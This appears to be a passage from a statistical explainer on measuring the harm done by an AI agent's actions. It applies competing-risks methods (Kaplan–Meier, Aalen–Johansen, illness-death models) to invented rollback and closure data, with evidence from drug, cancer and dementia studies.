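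Putter and colleagues give an example from 329 men with HIV in Amsterdam, looking at which came first in each man, a diagnosis of AIDS or the appearance of a more aggressive form of the virus. They estimated the probability of each event by Kaplan–Meier, treating the other event as censoring. After 13 years the estimates were 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the aggressive form, which add up to 106.3%.

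For the 1,000 actions, separate Kaplan–Meier calculations give 15.3% for discovery, 30.6% for rollback and 41.7% for closure, which add up to 87.6%. This total is too high, because only an estimated 65.7% of actions have any event by day 90. The Aalen–Johansen estimates of 8.5%, 30.0% and 27.2% add up to exactly 65.7%. A total below 100% can therefore still be wrong, so the analyst needs to compare it with the estimate for all events together.

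### Where the extra 6.8 points come from

The gap between 15.3% and 8.5% is easier to see with a bookkeeping method that Efron introduced and Therneau (2023) describes in *Brier scores and the redistribute-to-the-right algorithm*. Every subject starts with a weight of 1. When observation of a subject ends, the analyst divides its weight equally among the subjects still under observation, who then stand for themselves and for part of those who have left. Adding up the weights of the subjects with an event gives the same answer as the Kaplan–Meier product.

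The analyst calculates the Aalen–Johansen estimate by redistributing weight only from actions that are truly censored. On day 30, the analyst spreads the weight of the 180 censored actions equally over the 500 that remain, so each counts as 1.36 actions. On day 60, another 80 are censored, and redistributing their weight makes each of the remaining 200 count as 1.90. Rolled-back and closed actions keep their weight because the analyst knows what happened to them.

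Treating rollbacks and closures as censoring also redistributes their weight to the actions still in the risk set, so by day 70 each of the 200 remaining actions counts as 4.70 actions.

| Day | Discoveries | Weight of each, Aalen–Johansen | Weight of each, Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.36 | 1.96 |
| 70 | 20 | 1.90 | 4.70 |
| Weighted total | 60 | 85.3 | 153.3 |

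The difference of 68 discoveries per 1,000 actions comes from the rolled-back and closed actions. Kaplan–Meier in effect gives the 300 rolled-back actions the same later discovery hazards as the actions that remained, 4% on day 40 and 10% on day 70. At those rates, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6%, which adds 40.8 discoveries. It also in effect applies the 10% hazard on day 70 to the closed actions, which number 272 per 1,000 after allowing for censoring, and this adds the other 27.2.

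If all 300 rollbacks were complete and came before any harm, the 40.8 are discoveries of harm that never happened. Some of the 27.2 could be real, because a former customer could still find a wrong payment. Therneau objects to redistributing this weight because it treats someone who has died of cancer as still at risk of dying of heart disease.

Weights can become very large late in a study. Satagopan and colleagues followed 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder, to see how many developed a blood cancer. When they treated death as ordinary censoring, the estimated share without blood cancer was 41.2% just before 498 months, with 11 patients left at risk. A single diagnosis in that month lowered it to 37.5%. That patient had the weight of about 28 of the original 755 people, and much of that weight came from people who had died.

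### Why one minus Kaplan–Meier is never the lower figure

The order of the two estimates does not depend on the invented numbers. Write *h*ⱼ for the discovery hazard *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ and *K*ⱼ for the Kaplan–Meier estimate after day *t*ⱼ, with *K*₀ = 1. Each step multiplies the previous value by 1 − *h*ⱼ, so the drop on that day is

*K*ⱼ₋₁ − *K*ⱼ = *K*ⱼ₋₁ × *h*ⱼ.

The total drop up to time *t* is one minus Kaplan–Meier, which can therefore be written as a sum:

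1 − *K*(*t*) = *K*₀*h*₁ + *K*₁*h*₂ + *K*₂*h*₃ + …

The Aalen–Johansen estimate is a sum of the same form over the same days:

*F*(*t*) = *S*₀*h*₁ + *S*₁*h*₂ + *S*₂*h*₃ + …

On each day the analyst multiplies *K* by 1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ and *S* by 1 − (*d*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ. Since *c*ⱼ can't be negative, the factor for *S* is never larger than the factor for *K*. Both start at 1, so *S* is never above *K*, and each term in the sum for *F* is at most the matching term for 1 − *K*. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore at least as large as the cumulative incidence estimate on the same data.

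The proof also shows that the two estimates are equal up to time *t* if and only if no competing event came before a discovery in that period. A competing event makes *S* smaller than *K* from that day on, but this affects the estimates only if a discovery follows, because the hazard is zero on days without a discovery.

| Day | One minus Kaplan–Meier | Aalen–Johansen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
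| 20, after 300 rollbacks | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 70 | 15.3% | 8.5% |

The Kaplan–Meier and cumulative incidence estimates are still the same on day 39, even though 300 actions have already been rolled back. They begin to differ at the next discovery of harm.

The proof doesn't assume that rollbacks are more or less common among harmful actions. Austin and colleagues make the same point about patients, that treating a competing event as censoring overstates the incidence even when the two risks are unrelated. Showing that operators rolled actions back at random would not reduce the 15.3% to 8.5%, though it would help justify interpreting the 15.3% as a net risk. However, *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes independence between competing risks as untestable, because nobody can observe when the second event would have happened. The cumulative incidence doesn't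 depend on that independence, but it does depend on independent censoring for the 260 actions with short records. If those actions were unusually harmful, both estimates could be too low.

### A formula for constant hazards

Sometimes an operator has only totals, such as the number of discoveries, the number of competing events and the total time under observation. These are enough for an estimate if the hazards stay constant over time. Let *λ* be the discovery hazard per day and *ρ* the hazard of a competing event. The share of actions with no event by day *s* is then exp(−(*λ* + *ρ*)*s*). In a short interval d*s* after that, discoveries occur in a fraction *λ* d*s* of them. Adding up these contributions from day 0 to day *t* gives

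*F*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *λ* exp(−(*λ* + *ρ*)*s*) d*s* = [*λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*)] × (1 − exp(−(*λ* + *ρ*)*t*)).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of all events that are discoveries. The rest of the formula is the probability that any event has happened by day *t*. The whole formula is the Aalen–Johansen sum with a smooth curve in place of the steps.

To estimate *λ*, the analyst divides the number of discoveries by the total time at risk. Stegherr and colleagues call this the incidence density and use the same denominator for competing events. The 1,000 actions spent 44,800 action-days in the risk set between them. With 60 discoveries and 500 competing events, *λ* is 0.00134 per day and *ρ* is 0.01116. Over 90 days,

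*F*(90) = (60/560) × (1 − exp(−1.125)) = 0.107 × 0.675 = 7.2%.

This is lower than the 8.5% from Aalen–Johansen because the hazards in the invented data are not constant. Discovery becomes more likely as an action ages, and the 260 actions with short records added many early days to the total but no late ones, which lowers the average rate. If all 260 had been followed to day 90 and had behaved like the rest, the formula would have given about 8.6%.

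Leaving out *ρ* causes a larger error. The usual formula for converting a single rate into a probability, 1 − exp(−*λt*), is the constant-hazard counterpart of one minus Kaplan–Meier, and it gives 11.4%. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times* (Stegherr and colleagues, 2020) found that in the SAVVY project's drug trials, assuming constant hazards was hardly a problem once the calculation allowed for competing events.

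The formula also shows how the size of the error depends on the competing hazard. In the table below, *λ* stays at 0.00134 per day and follow-up at 90 days.

| Competing hazard | Ignoring competing events | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Half the observed rate | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| The observed rate | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Twice the observed rate | 11.4% | 5.0% |

If an operator doubled its rate of rollbacks and closures, the middle column would not change, but the share of actions with a discovery would fall by almost a third. *Estimating cumulative incidences in the presence of right-censoring and competing risks* (Postmus, Demissei and Hillege, 2016) also reports that the bias depends on the total event rate and on the size of the competing hazard relative to the hazard of interest. In its example, a trial of 1,023 heart-failure patients, the estimated risk of readmission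 to hospital within 18 months was 28.4% when deaths were treated as censoring and 26.0% when they were treated as competing events.

The gap between the two formulas also grows with the length of follow-up. For short periods it is roughly *λρt*²/2, so doubling the follow-up about quadruples the gap. With the observed rates, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point at day 10 and more than four points at day 90.

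Over very long periods, the probability of discovery levels off at *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), or 10.7% for the invented data, if the formula includes competing events. If it leaves them out, the probability approaches 100%, which would mean that someone eventually discovers harm from every action the agent took. Most actions presumably do no harm, so the discovery hazard can't stay constant indefinitely, and an operator with 90 days of records shouldn't use either formula to predict the total after several years.

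## How large was the error in clinical trials?

The gap between 15.3% and 8.5% comes from invented data, so it doesn't show how much the choice of method matters in practice. The best measurements of that come from drug trials, where statisticians have applied the different methods to the same patients and compared the estimates.

In a trial, an *adverse event* is any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that appears during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Patients join at different times, so when the trial closes, staff have watched some for much longer than others. Some patients die before they have the adverse event being studied, and others stop taking the drug. In cancer trials, according to *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018), patients often take the drug until their disease gets worse, and staff record adverse events for only a limited time after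 that.

The closing date of a trial corresponds to the date of the analysis in an operator's records, a death to a complete rollback, and the end of treatment to an account closure that ends the record. The comparison is weakest on detection. Trial staff look for side effects, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed because nobody is looking for it.

### What SAVVY found

The drug-safety project SAVVY used 17 randomised trials from ten organisations, nine of them drug companies. The trials had between 200 and 7,171 patients each and together covered 186 types of adverse event. Median follow-up was 927 days in the groups that received the experimental treatment. The companies ran programs written by university statisticians on their own patient records and shared only summary results.

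The true risk in a real trial is unknown, so Stegherr and colleagues used the Aalen–Johansen estimate as the benchmark and divided the other estimates by it. The table gives the average ratios for the experimental groups at the end of follow-up, next to the same ratios for the 1,000 invented actions.

| Method | SAVVY, average ratio to benchmark | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0.97 | 0.70 |
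| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 1.21 | 1.80 |
| Aalen–Johansen, only deaths (or rollbacks) as competing events | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Constant hazards, allowing for competing events | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Constant hazards, ignoring competing events | 2.10 | 1.33 |

The third row is relevant to account closures. In SAVVY, most competing events were events other than death that ended the recording, such as stopping treatment. Counting only deaths as competing events and treating the rest as ordinary censoring removed only a small part of the Kaplan–Meier error.

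Some individual errors were far larger than the averages. The largest underestimate and the largest overestimate came from the same side effect, in a group of 274 patients. Three patients had it, 17 died first, 180 had another competing event, and 74 had no event before their records ended. The benchmark was 3.7%. The raw proportion was 1.1%, less than a third of the benchmark, and one minus Kaplan–Meier was 20.8%, more than five times the benchmark.

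With three cases, one minus Kaplan–Meier can reach 20.8% only if at least one case occurred when fewer than 20 patients were still at risk. The fivefold error therefore depends on very few people, and its 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) runs from 1.8 to 17. In a second example with more cases, 44 of 752 patients had the side effect and 63% had records that ended with no event. The raw proportion was 5.9%, compared with a benchmark of 10.9%.

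Errors of this size can change the frequency category listed for a side effect in a drug's official description. Under European guidance, a side effect is very rare if its risk is below 0.01%, rare below 0.1%, uncommon below 1%, common below 10%, and very common from 10% upwards. One minus Kaplan–Meier put 16 of the 186 side effects in a higher category than the benchmark did, 14 of them in "very common" instead of "common". The raw proportion put only two in a different category from the benchmark. But the categories are so wide that 1.1% and 3.7% both count as common. In the invented data, the harm is "common" by the raw proportion and by Aalen–Johansen, and "very common" by one minus Kaplan–Meier.

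To check the benchmark itself, the Aalen–Johansen estimate, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2020) simulated trials with known risks in *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities in the presence of varying follow-up*, using 1,000 data sets for each scenario. At the end of follow-up, the average Aalen–Johansen estimate was within a quarter of a percentage point of the true risk in every scenario they present in detail. In the worst scenario, the true risk was 13%, but one minus Kaplan–Meier averaged about 75%, typically five and a half times the benchmark. (A later summary by Rufibach and colleagues gives a factor of four for the simulations.) The hazard of the side effect rose steeply with time in that scenario, so most patients had a competing event before the side effect became likely.

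### Why errors in two groups need not cancel

An operator comparing the harm done by two agents cannot rely on the errors in the two estimates to cancel out. In SAVVY, one minus Kaplan–Meier was on average 1.19 times the benchmark in the experimental groups and 1.32 times in the control groups, because control patients had more competing events. Rufibach and colleagues found that the *risk ratio*, which is the risk in the experimental group divided by the risk in the control group, was therefore on average only 0.84 of its benchmark value. With an error of that size, a drug that doubled the risk of a side effect would appear to raise it by about 68%.

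They also graded each difference as no effect, minor, considerable or major, using rules adapted from the German institute that assesses drug benefits. Switching from Aalen–Johansen to Kaplan–Meier changed the grade for 40 of 155 side effects, lowering it for 32 and raising it for 8. Eight differences fell from major to no effect.

Risk ratios from the raw proportion averaged 0.997 of the benchmark, but one was nearly three times too high, and 17 of 156 grades changed. The small errors in a ratio's two proportions can add up in a particular trial even if they cancel on average.

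In a leukaemia trial of 200 older patients, the choice of estimator reversed which group appeared to be at greater risk. Of these patients, 96 received a drug called ATRA on top of other treatment. Stegherr and colleagues compared the groups' risk of a severe shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. At the end of follow-up, the risk ratio was 1.16 by Aalen–Johansen, which suggests more harm with ATRA, and 0.63 by one minus Kaplan–Meier, which suggests less. Patients on ATRA lived longer and fewer of them had a competing event, so one minus Kaplan–Meier inflated their risk less than the other group's.

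Neither ratio is strong evidence about ATRA, since both confidence intervals include 1. The Kaplan–Meier ratio also depended heavily on the cutoff day. It was 1.04 when both groups were cut off at day 802 and 0.91 when they were cut off at day 353, while the Aalen–Johansen ratio was close to 1.2 at both cutoffs.

One minus Kaplan–Meier can also make a risk ratio too high. In the simulation with the fivefold overestimate, only one of the two groups had so many early competing events, and the risk ratio was about five times too high. For agents, this method would probably make a version with a faster rollback system look worse than it is, because more of its actions would have an early competing event.

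### Breast cancer and other medical data

Drug trials often follow patients for two or three years. Breast cancer research follows them for much longer, which gives older patients more time to die of something else. *Influence of Competing Risks on Estimates of Recurrence Risk* (Saleh, Nadler and colleagues, 2020) examined 14 papers by the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, which pools data from many trials and usually reports one minus Kaplan–Meier. Ten of the papers gave enough information to correct the estimates, and in eight of these the correction was more than 10% of the published risk.

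| Outcome | Reduction, as a share of the Kaplan–Meier risk | Kaplan–Meier risk as a multiple of the corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer returns in or near the breast | 28.4% | 1.40 |
| Cancer returns elsewhere in the body | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| Death from breast cancer | 6.7% | 1.07 |

The average reduction was 2.2% in years 0 to 4 of follow-up and 18.9% beyond ten years. The gap in the invented data also widens with time.

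These figures are weaker evidence than SAVVY's. Saleh and colleagues had no patient records and predicted each corrected risk from two numbers, the published Kaplan–Meier risk and the share of all events that were competing events. The formula can't account for which events came first in a particular trial. It also couldn't handle women who had several events in sequence, and Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the estimated error. In most of the papers, the correction did not change which treatment did better.

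*Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018) pooled 55 studies that had used both methods and reported larger average errors. Kaplan–Meier estimates were 1.41 times the cumulative incidence overall and 2.36 times in studies with high rates of competing events. Researchers who use both methods probably do so because they expect a difference, so 1.41 may be too high for medical studies in general.

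A competing event can be a good outcome. *Lessons learned*, an analysis of hospital patients, treats discharge as competing with death in hospital. In one comparison, the estimated risk of dying within 30 days was 24% when the analysis allowed for discharges and 37% when it ignored them. Discharge is a good parallel for someone reversing an agent's action before it does harm.

The mistake is also common in prominent research. Austin and Fine reviewed 40 randomised trials in leading medical journals and judged that competing risks could affect 31 of them. Of those, 24 reported a Kaplan–Meier analysis and only five reported using cumulative incidence. Rufibach and colleagues found that none of six official guidelines on drug safety mentioned competing events, although several recommend Kaplan–Meier or similar methods. An operator that took its reporting rules from medicine could easily make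 the same error.

### When a simple method is good enough

The average errors in SAVVY were modest. A raw proportion 3% below the benchmark would put a 10% risk at 9.7%, a difference that would rarely matter. Even the average Kaplan–Meier error would put it at only about 12%.

The raw proportion did well because 12 of the 17 trials were cancer trials, in which side effects and competing events tend to come early and ordinary censoring comes late. Most patients had already had an event of some type by the time observation ended, so ignoring censoring, as the raw proportion does, had little effect on the result. According to Allignol et al. (2016), the raw proportion is a correct estimator only if researchers know whether each patient has died and whether each has had the side effect. Rufibach and colleagues accept that it may be good enough when follow-up is complete and equally long for everyone.

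The simulations showed the same pattern. With no censoring, the raw proportion equalled the Aalen–Johansen estimate exactly. In a scenario with the same hazards but 28% of records censored, the raw proportion was about 25% too low at the end of follow-up and 8% too low at an earlier cut-off.

Kaplan–Meier overstates risk very little when competing events are rare. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair in patients with chronic kidney disease* compared two surgical methods in groups of 1,659 patients, of whom fewer than 2% died within 180 days. It reports that Kaplan–Meier overstated the risks of complications by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points, without changing which method did better. Most of that gap probably has a cause other than deaths. If 2% of patients died and about 10% of them would otherwise have had a complication later, ignoring the deaths would add only about 0.2 points.

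The companies in SAVVY chose which trials to contribute, and nearly all the side effects were common or very common. The averages therefore can't be generalized to other diseases, let alone to AI agents.

### What would make the error larger or smaller for agents

Everything from here on is inference from the medical results and the arithmetic, because the trials contain no agents.

The error can't be predicted from the number of rollbacks alone. In SAVVY, an average of 53% of patients had a competing event, close to the 50% of actions in the invented data. Yet one minus Kaplan–Meier was 1.21 times the benchmark in SAVVY and 1.80 times in the invented data. Timing explains much of the difference, since the 300 rollbacks in the invented data came on day 20, before two thirds of the discoveries.

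Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, isolates the effect of the order of events with two imaginary groups of 100 patients. In each group, 30 patients relapse, 40 die without relapse and 30 remain free of both, so the true risk of relapse is 30%. One minus Kaplan–Meier is 50% in the group where all the deaths come first and 30% in the group where all the relapses come first.

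If the 300 rollbacks among the 1,000 actions had come on day 80 instead of day 20, with the rest of the record unchanged, one minus Kaplan–Meier would be 8.3% and Aalen–Johansen 7.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 6.8 percentage points to 1.0. The Kaplan–Meier error should therefore be large when software reverses suspicious actions within hours but customers take weeks to notice harm. It should be small if customers usually notice within minutes and rollbacks come days later.

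Espuny-Pujol also compares six medical data sets, in which the overstatement ranged from 0.4 to 14.6 points. In two of them, about 40% of the recorded events were competing events and the order of events was almost the same, but the overstatement was 7.7 points in one and 0.4 in the other. Timing therefore does not fully explain the size of the error. The more likely reason for the difference is that 89% of the patients in the second data set had no recorded event of any type, compared with 42% in the first. If hardly any of an AI agent's actions end in either a discovery or a rollback, the choice between the two methods matters little.

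Short observation affects the two simple methods differently. Reporting the risk at 45 days instead of 90 reduces the Kaplan–Meier error, to 1.2 points in the invented data. But having many short records doesn't remove the error in a 90-day estimate. Espuny-Pujol's simulations suggest that independent censoring mainly makes the estimate less precise.

Short records are the main source of error in the raw proportion, and a busy agent produces them constantly. SAVVY used completed trials, while an operator's log is more like a trial halfway through, when many patients have only just joined. If the operator adds 1,000 new actions to the file, all less than ten days old and with no events so far, the raw proportion falls from 6.0% to 3.0%, although the agent has not become any safer. The Aalen–Johansen estimate stays at 8.5%, because the new actions leave the risk set before the first discovery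 on day 10. The raw proportion would be about a third of this benchmark, as in SAVVY's worst case, and would keep falling as long as the agent's workload grew quickly enough.

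## When do the estimates understate the harm that remains?

The Aalen–Johansen estimate is the right benchmark for discovered harm, and the drug trials used it that way. But an operator may want to know how much harm an agent has done, including harm nobody has found. The 8.5% estimate for the invented data covers only discovered harm.

Suppose that, for ten of the 20 actions whose harm came to light on day 70, the harm already existed on day 50, and the ten customers noticed it and closed their accounts that day without telling the operator. If only discovery by the operator's staff counts, the file now has 210 closures on day 50 instead of 200, and 10 discoveries on day 70 from a risk set of 190. The Aalen–Johansen estimate falls from 8.5% to 6.7%, and one minus Kaplan–Meier falls from 15.3% to 10.9%, so the agent looks safer even though it did the same harm.

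One minus Kaplan–Meier is never lower than the cumulative incidence of discovery, but it can be lower than the share of actions that did harm. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that the gap between one minus Kaplan–Meier and the cumulative incidence, divided by one minus Kaplan–Meier, is the probability that a competing event came first among subjects who would otherwise have had the event of interest. In the invented data, this probability is 44% (6.8 points out of 15.3), provided the endings were unrelated to harm.

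Jeanselme and colleagues call the gap an overestimate of risk because they assume the event of interest can no longer occur after a competing event. That assumption holds after a patient's death or a complete rollback. But closing an account doesn't correct a wrong payment, so part of the supposed overestimate may be real harm.

### A state for undiscovered harm

The usual competing-risks model has a single starting state, "no event yet". To allow for hidden harm, the analyst splits that state and each ending in two.

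| State | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| No harm | An open record without a discovery |
| Undiscovered harm | An open record without a discovery |
| Discovered harm | A dated discovery |
| Ended, no harm left | A dated rollback or closure |
| Ended, harm left | A dated rollback or closure |

An action moves from "no harm" to "undiscovered harm" when the harm begins. If the harm is immediate, as when an agent deletes a file that someone is using, the action starts in "undiscovered harm". From there it can move to "discovered harm", or its record can end first. A rollback or account closure can also end the record of an action that has done no harm. A rollback that fully undoes an undiscovered harm moves the action to "ended, no harm left", but closing an account usually undoes nothing.

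The operator can't tell the first two states apart, or the last two. The discovery hazard therefore combines two unknown quantities:

discovery hazard on day *t* = *p*(*t*) × *b*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the risk set that has undiscovered harm just before day *t*, and *b*(*t*) is the probability that someone discovers such a harm that day. The 4% hazard on day 40 could mean that 8% of the 500 actions had done harm and people noticed half of it. It could also mean that 40% had done harm and people noticed a tenth. Both give 20 discoveries, but the first leaves 20 harms undiscovered and the second leaves 180.

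Suppose no new harm begins in the meantime, and customers close their accounts on day 50 for reasons unrelated to harm. The 200 closures would still hide about 8 harms in the first case and 75 in the second.

If harm drives customers away, account closures hide more of it. The closures also remove harmful actions from the risk set, which lowers *p*(*t*) and therefore the later discovery hazards. Kaplan–Meier then assigns the closed accounts a hazard that is too low, because those accounts had more harm than the ones that stayed open.

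### Dementia that nobody diagnosed before death

Dementia researchers have the same problem because they examine people only every few years, and some people develop dementia after one examination and die before the next. Joly, Commenges and colleagues (2002), in *A penalized likelihood approach for an illness-death model with interval-censored data*, point out that treating these deaths as censoring biases the estimated rate of dementia downwards.

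In the drug trials, treating deaths as censoring made the estimated risk of side effects too high, though staff generally knew whether a patient had had the side effect before dying. In the dementia studies, staff often don't know whether a patient had developed dementia before dying, so some cases are missing from the count and the estimated risk can be too low. Both errors can occur in the same data and partly offset each other.

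Joly and colleagues use an *illness-death model*, which has three states: healthy, ill and dead. People can die whether they are healthy or ill. *Modèles illness-death pour données censurées par intervalle* (2013), a French doctoral thesis, explains that someone who died without a diagnosis could have gone directly from healthy to dead since the last visit, or could have developed dementia that was never diagnosed. The model gives each path a probability instead of assuming that the person died without dementia.

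The calculation can be adapted to an agent's actions. Suppose a check finds no harm, the account closes *g* days later, and only a check can reveal harm. Let *α* be the daily rate at which harm begins, *ρ*₀ the closure rate for accounts without harm, and *ρ*₁ the closure rate for accounts with undiscovered harm. If all three are constant, the likelihoods of the two paths are

no harm before the closure: exp(−(*α* + *ρ*₀)*g*) × *ρ*₀

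harm before the closure: ∫₀ᵍ exp(−(*α* + *ρ*₀)*u*) × *α* × exp(−*ρ*₁(*g* − *u*)) × *ρ*₁ d*u*

In the second line, the harm begins *u* days after the check, and the integral sums over every possible *u*. The probability that the closure hides harm is the second line divided by the sum of both lines. The table uses invented rates of 0.2% a day for new harm and 1% a day for closures without harm.

| Days from last check to closure | Closure rate with harm | Probability that the closure hides harm |
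|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% a day | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3% a day | 9.2% |
| 40 | 1% a day | 7.7% |
| 40 | 3% a day | 14.6% |

Longer gaps between checks and a stronger link between harm and closure both increase the amount of hidden harm.

Leffondré, Touraine and colleagues (2013), in *Interval-censored time-to-event and competing risk with death*, compared the illness-death model with the standard practice of treating people who died undiagnosed as censored at their last visit. They already expected that practice to underestimate how often the disease occurs, and examined whether it also distorts the estimated effects of risk factors. *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data* (2025) cites the comparison as proof that the illness-death model is better when visits are intermittent. Leffondré and colleagues recommend the model when visits are far apart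 and the risk factor also affects death.

*Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* reports that, in simulations, censoring at the date of death gave biased effects for risk factors linked to death, as did censoring at the last visit. Boucquemont, Metzger and colleagues (2014) report in *Should We Use Standard Survival Models or the Illness-Death Model* that the bias from censoring at the last visit can go in either direction, depending on how strongly the factor affects the disease and death, and on how many people die.

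Boucquemont, Leffondré and colleagues applied both approaches to 1,519 people with chronic kidney disease. They studied progression to the most severe stage, which doctors could detect only by measuring kidney function or when treatment for kidney failure began. Of the patients, 111 died without a recorded progression, and a quarter of those had their last measurement more than three and a half years before death. For a 50-year-old man with a particular set of test results, the estimated probability of progression within five years was 36% in the standard model, which treated deaths as censoring, and 56% in the illness-death model.

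Deaths probably don't explain the whole difference. The standard model also assumed that living patients had not progressed since their last measurement, and many more patients were alive than had died. Still, the example shows that treating competing events as censoring can produce too low an estimate when cases go unseen.

The same study suggests a way to spot account closures caused by harm. In the standard model, patients with worse kidney function at the start were more likely to die without a recorded progression. In the illness-death model, this link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Boucquemont and colleagues suspect that some of these patients had progressed unseen before they died, but note that the illness-death model may have lacked the power to detect a real effect. If accounts in which an agent made payments close unusually often, the operator has a reason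 to check them for undiscovered payment errors.

Hidden cases can also distort a trend. Dementia appeared to become less common over recent decades in many studies, including a long-running study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts. In *Dementia incidence trend in England and Wales, 2002–19*, Chen, Bandosz and colleagues (2023) explain that a change in death rates can produce such a trend by itself, because it changes how many people die before diagnosis. Similarly, an operator's discovery rate could fall from one quarter to the next only because customers leave sooner.

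Chen and colleagues fitted two models to survey data from England. A standard model that ignored hidden cases showed a fall of 14.7% from 2002 to 2010, followed by a rise of 19.9% by 2014. A three-state model showed a fall of 28.8% from 2002 to 2008 and a rise of 25.2% by 2016. The models agreed that the rate fell and then rose, but not on the size of the changes or the turning point. (The three-state model also allowed for wrong diagnoses, so deaths may not account for all of the difference.)

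*Temporal Trends in Incidence of Dementia in a Birth Cohorts Analysis* (Staudt, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) applied a three-state model to Framingham data on 3,828 people born between 1915 and 1944 and found no convincing decline in dementia incidence. The estimated risk was lower for the youngest group, but that group had few cases and short follow-up.

Dementia researchers can estimate the hidden cases because they examine people who have no complaints and follow diagnosed patients until death. The follow-up shows how much dementia raises the death rate. An operator could run similar checks on open accounts, but the closure rate after a *discovered* harm is a poor guide to *ρ*₁. An apology and a refund may keep a customer who might otherwise have left after finding the same error alone. Directly checking a sample of the actions whose records ended is safer.

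### The correction

By day 90, each action has had a discovery, a rollback, a closure or no event. The share that ended in one of the first three ways with harm done is therefore

*H* = *F*(discovery) + *q*(rollback) × *F*(rollback) + *q*(closure) × *F*(closure).

Each *F* is a cumulative incidence by day 90, and each *q* is the share of actions with that ending that left harm. For the 1,000 actions, the three cumulative incidences are 8.5%, 30.0% and 27.2%. If an audit finds harm behind 2% of rollbacks and 10% of closures,

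*H* = 8.5% + 0.02 × 30.0% + 0.10 × 27.2% = 8.5% + 0.6% + 2.7% = 11.8%.

This lies between the Aalen–Johansen and Kaplan–Meier figures. With harm behind 30% of closures, the total is 17.3%, so even Kaplan–Meier's 15.3% is too low. The break-even share, at which the corrected total equals the Kaplan–Meier figure, is

*q*(closure) = (15.3% − 8.5% − 0.6%) / 27.2% = 22.8%.

| Share of closures that left harm | Corrected total, with harm behind 2% of rollbacks |
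|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 22.8% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 17.3% |
| 100% | 36.3% |

Kaplan–Meier's 15.3% is the total harm if 13.6% of rollbacks and 10% of closures left harm behind. An operator who reports one minus Kaplan–Meier as the total harm implicitly assumes these percentages without an audit. The first audit above found the same percentage for closures, and its total is lower only because a much smaller share of rollbacks left harm than Kaplan–Meier implies.

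Without an audit, each *q* could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The total could be as low as 8.5%, if no ended action left harm, or as high as 8.5% + 30.0% + 27.2% = 65.7%, if all did. The upper limit is hardly plausible, since it would mean that every rollback failed to prevent or repair harm, but ruling it out requires evidence about rollbacks that the dates in the file don't provide. Auditing only the rollbacks and finding harm behind 2% of them would narrow the range to 9.1%–36.3%. Auditing only the closures and finding harm behind 10% of them would instead narrow it to 11.2%–41.2%.

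The corrected total counts harm that an agent did, even if someone later repaired it. *Residual harm* is harm from executed actions that was not repaired, whether or not anyone discovered it. To estimate it, the analyst subtracts the discovered harms that someone fully repaired from the corrected total. If staff fully repaired half of the discovered harms, residual harm from these three groups would be 7.6% of actions instead of 11.8%.

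### How to audit ended actions

The operator first lists the actions with each type of ending and draws a random sample from each list, for example 100 of the 300 rollbacks and 100 of the 200 closures. The samples have to be random because using only closures that came with a complaint would probably give too high a share, and former customers who still answer emails may differ from those who don't.

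For each sampled action, an auditor compares the outside system's current state with what the user asked for and contacts the people the action could have affected, including any who were never the operator's customers. In the gym case, an auditor who spoke only to Andrew would not have learned whether the removed customer missed the class. The auditor then records whether the action left harm, when any harm began, and whether there was too little evidence to decide.

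Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking after a rollback that the mistaken effect is gone and that other people's later work has survived. In two of their database tests, someone had changed a row after the agent did, and the command meant to reverse the agent's change matched no rows. It preserved the later value, as intended, but restored nothing.

An operator can audit some groups more heavily than others. *A two decade dementia incidence comparison* describes a British study that fully assessed only a subset of participants, chosen to cover all ages and levels of cognitive ability, and used a statistical model to estimate the missing diagnoses. Suppose 40 of the 200 closed-account actions were payments. The operator audits all 40 and finds 12 harms, then audits 40 of the other 160 and finds 2. The raw share is 14 in 80, or 17.5%, but payments make up half of the sample and only a fifth of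 the 200 actions. Weighting the groups by their true sizes gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The calculation may also need to account for when closures occur. In the invented data, all closures fall on day 50, so each represents the same number of actions. In real data, later closures count for more in the cumulative incidence because they also represent actions whose observation ended earlier. If hidden harm is more common among late closures than early ones, the analyst should calculate *q* separately for each period and multiply it by the cumulative incidence added in that period.

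The operator also has to choose a cutoff for counting harm. A mistaken change to an insurance policy might do no harm until the customer makes a claim, weeks after closing the account. The operator can count all harm up to day 90, which gives every action the same period, or only harm that existed when the account closed, which gives a lower total. The operator should report which rule it used.

Audit findings belong in their own column. Suppose staff find an old payment error in an account that closed on day 50. Changing the closure to a discovery on day 50 would record a discovery that nobody made that day. If the analyst also included the error in *q*, the correction would then count the same harm twice.

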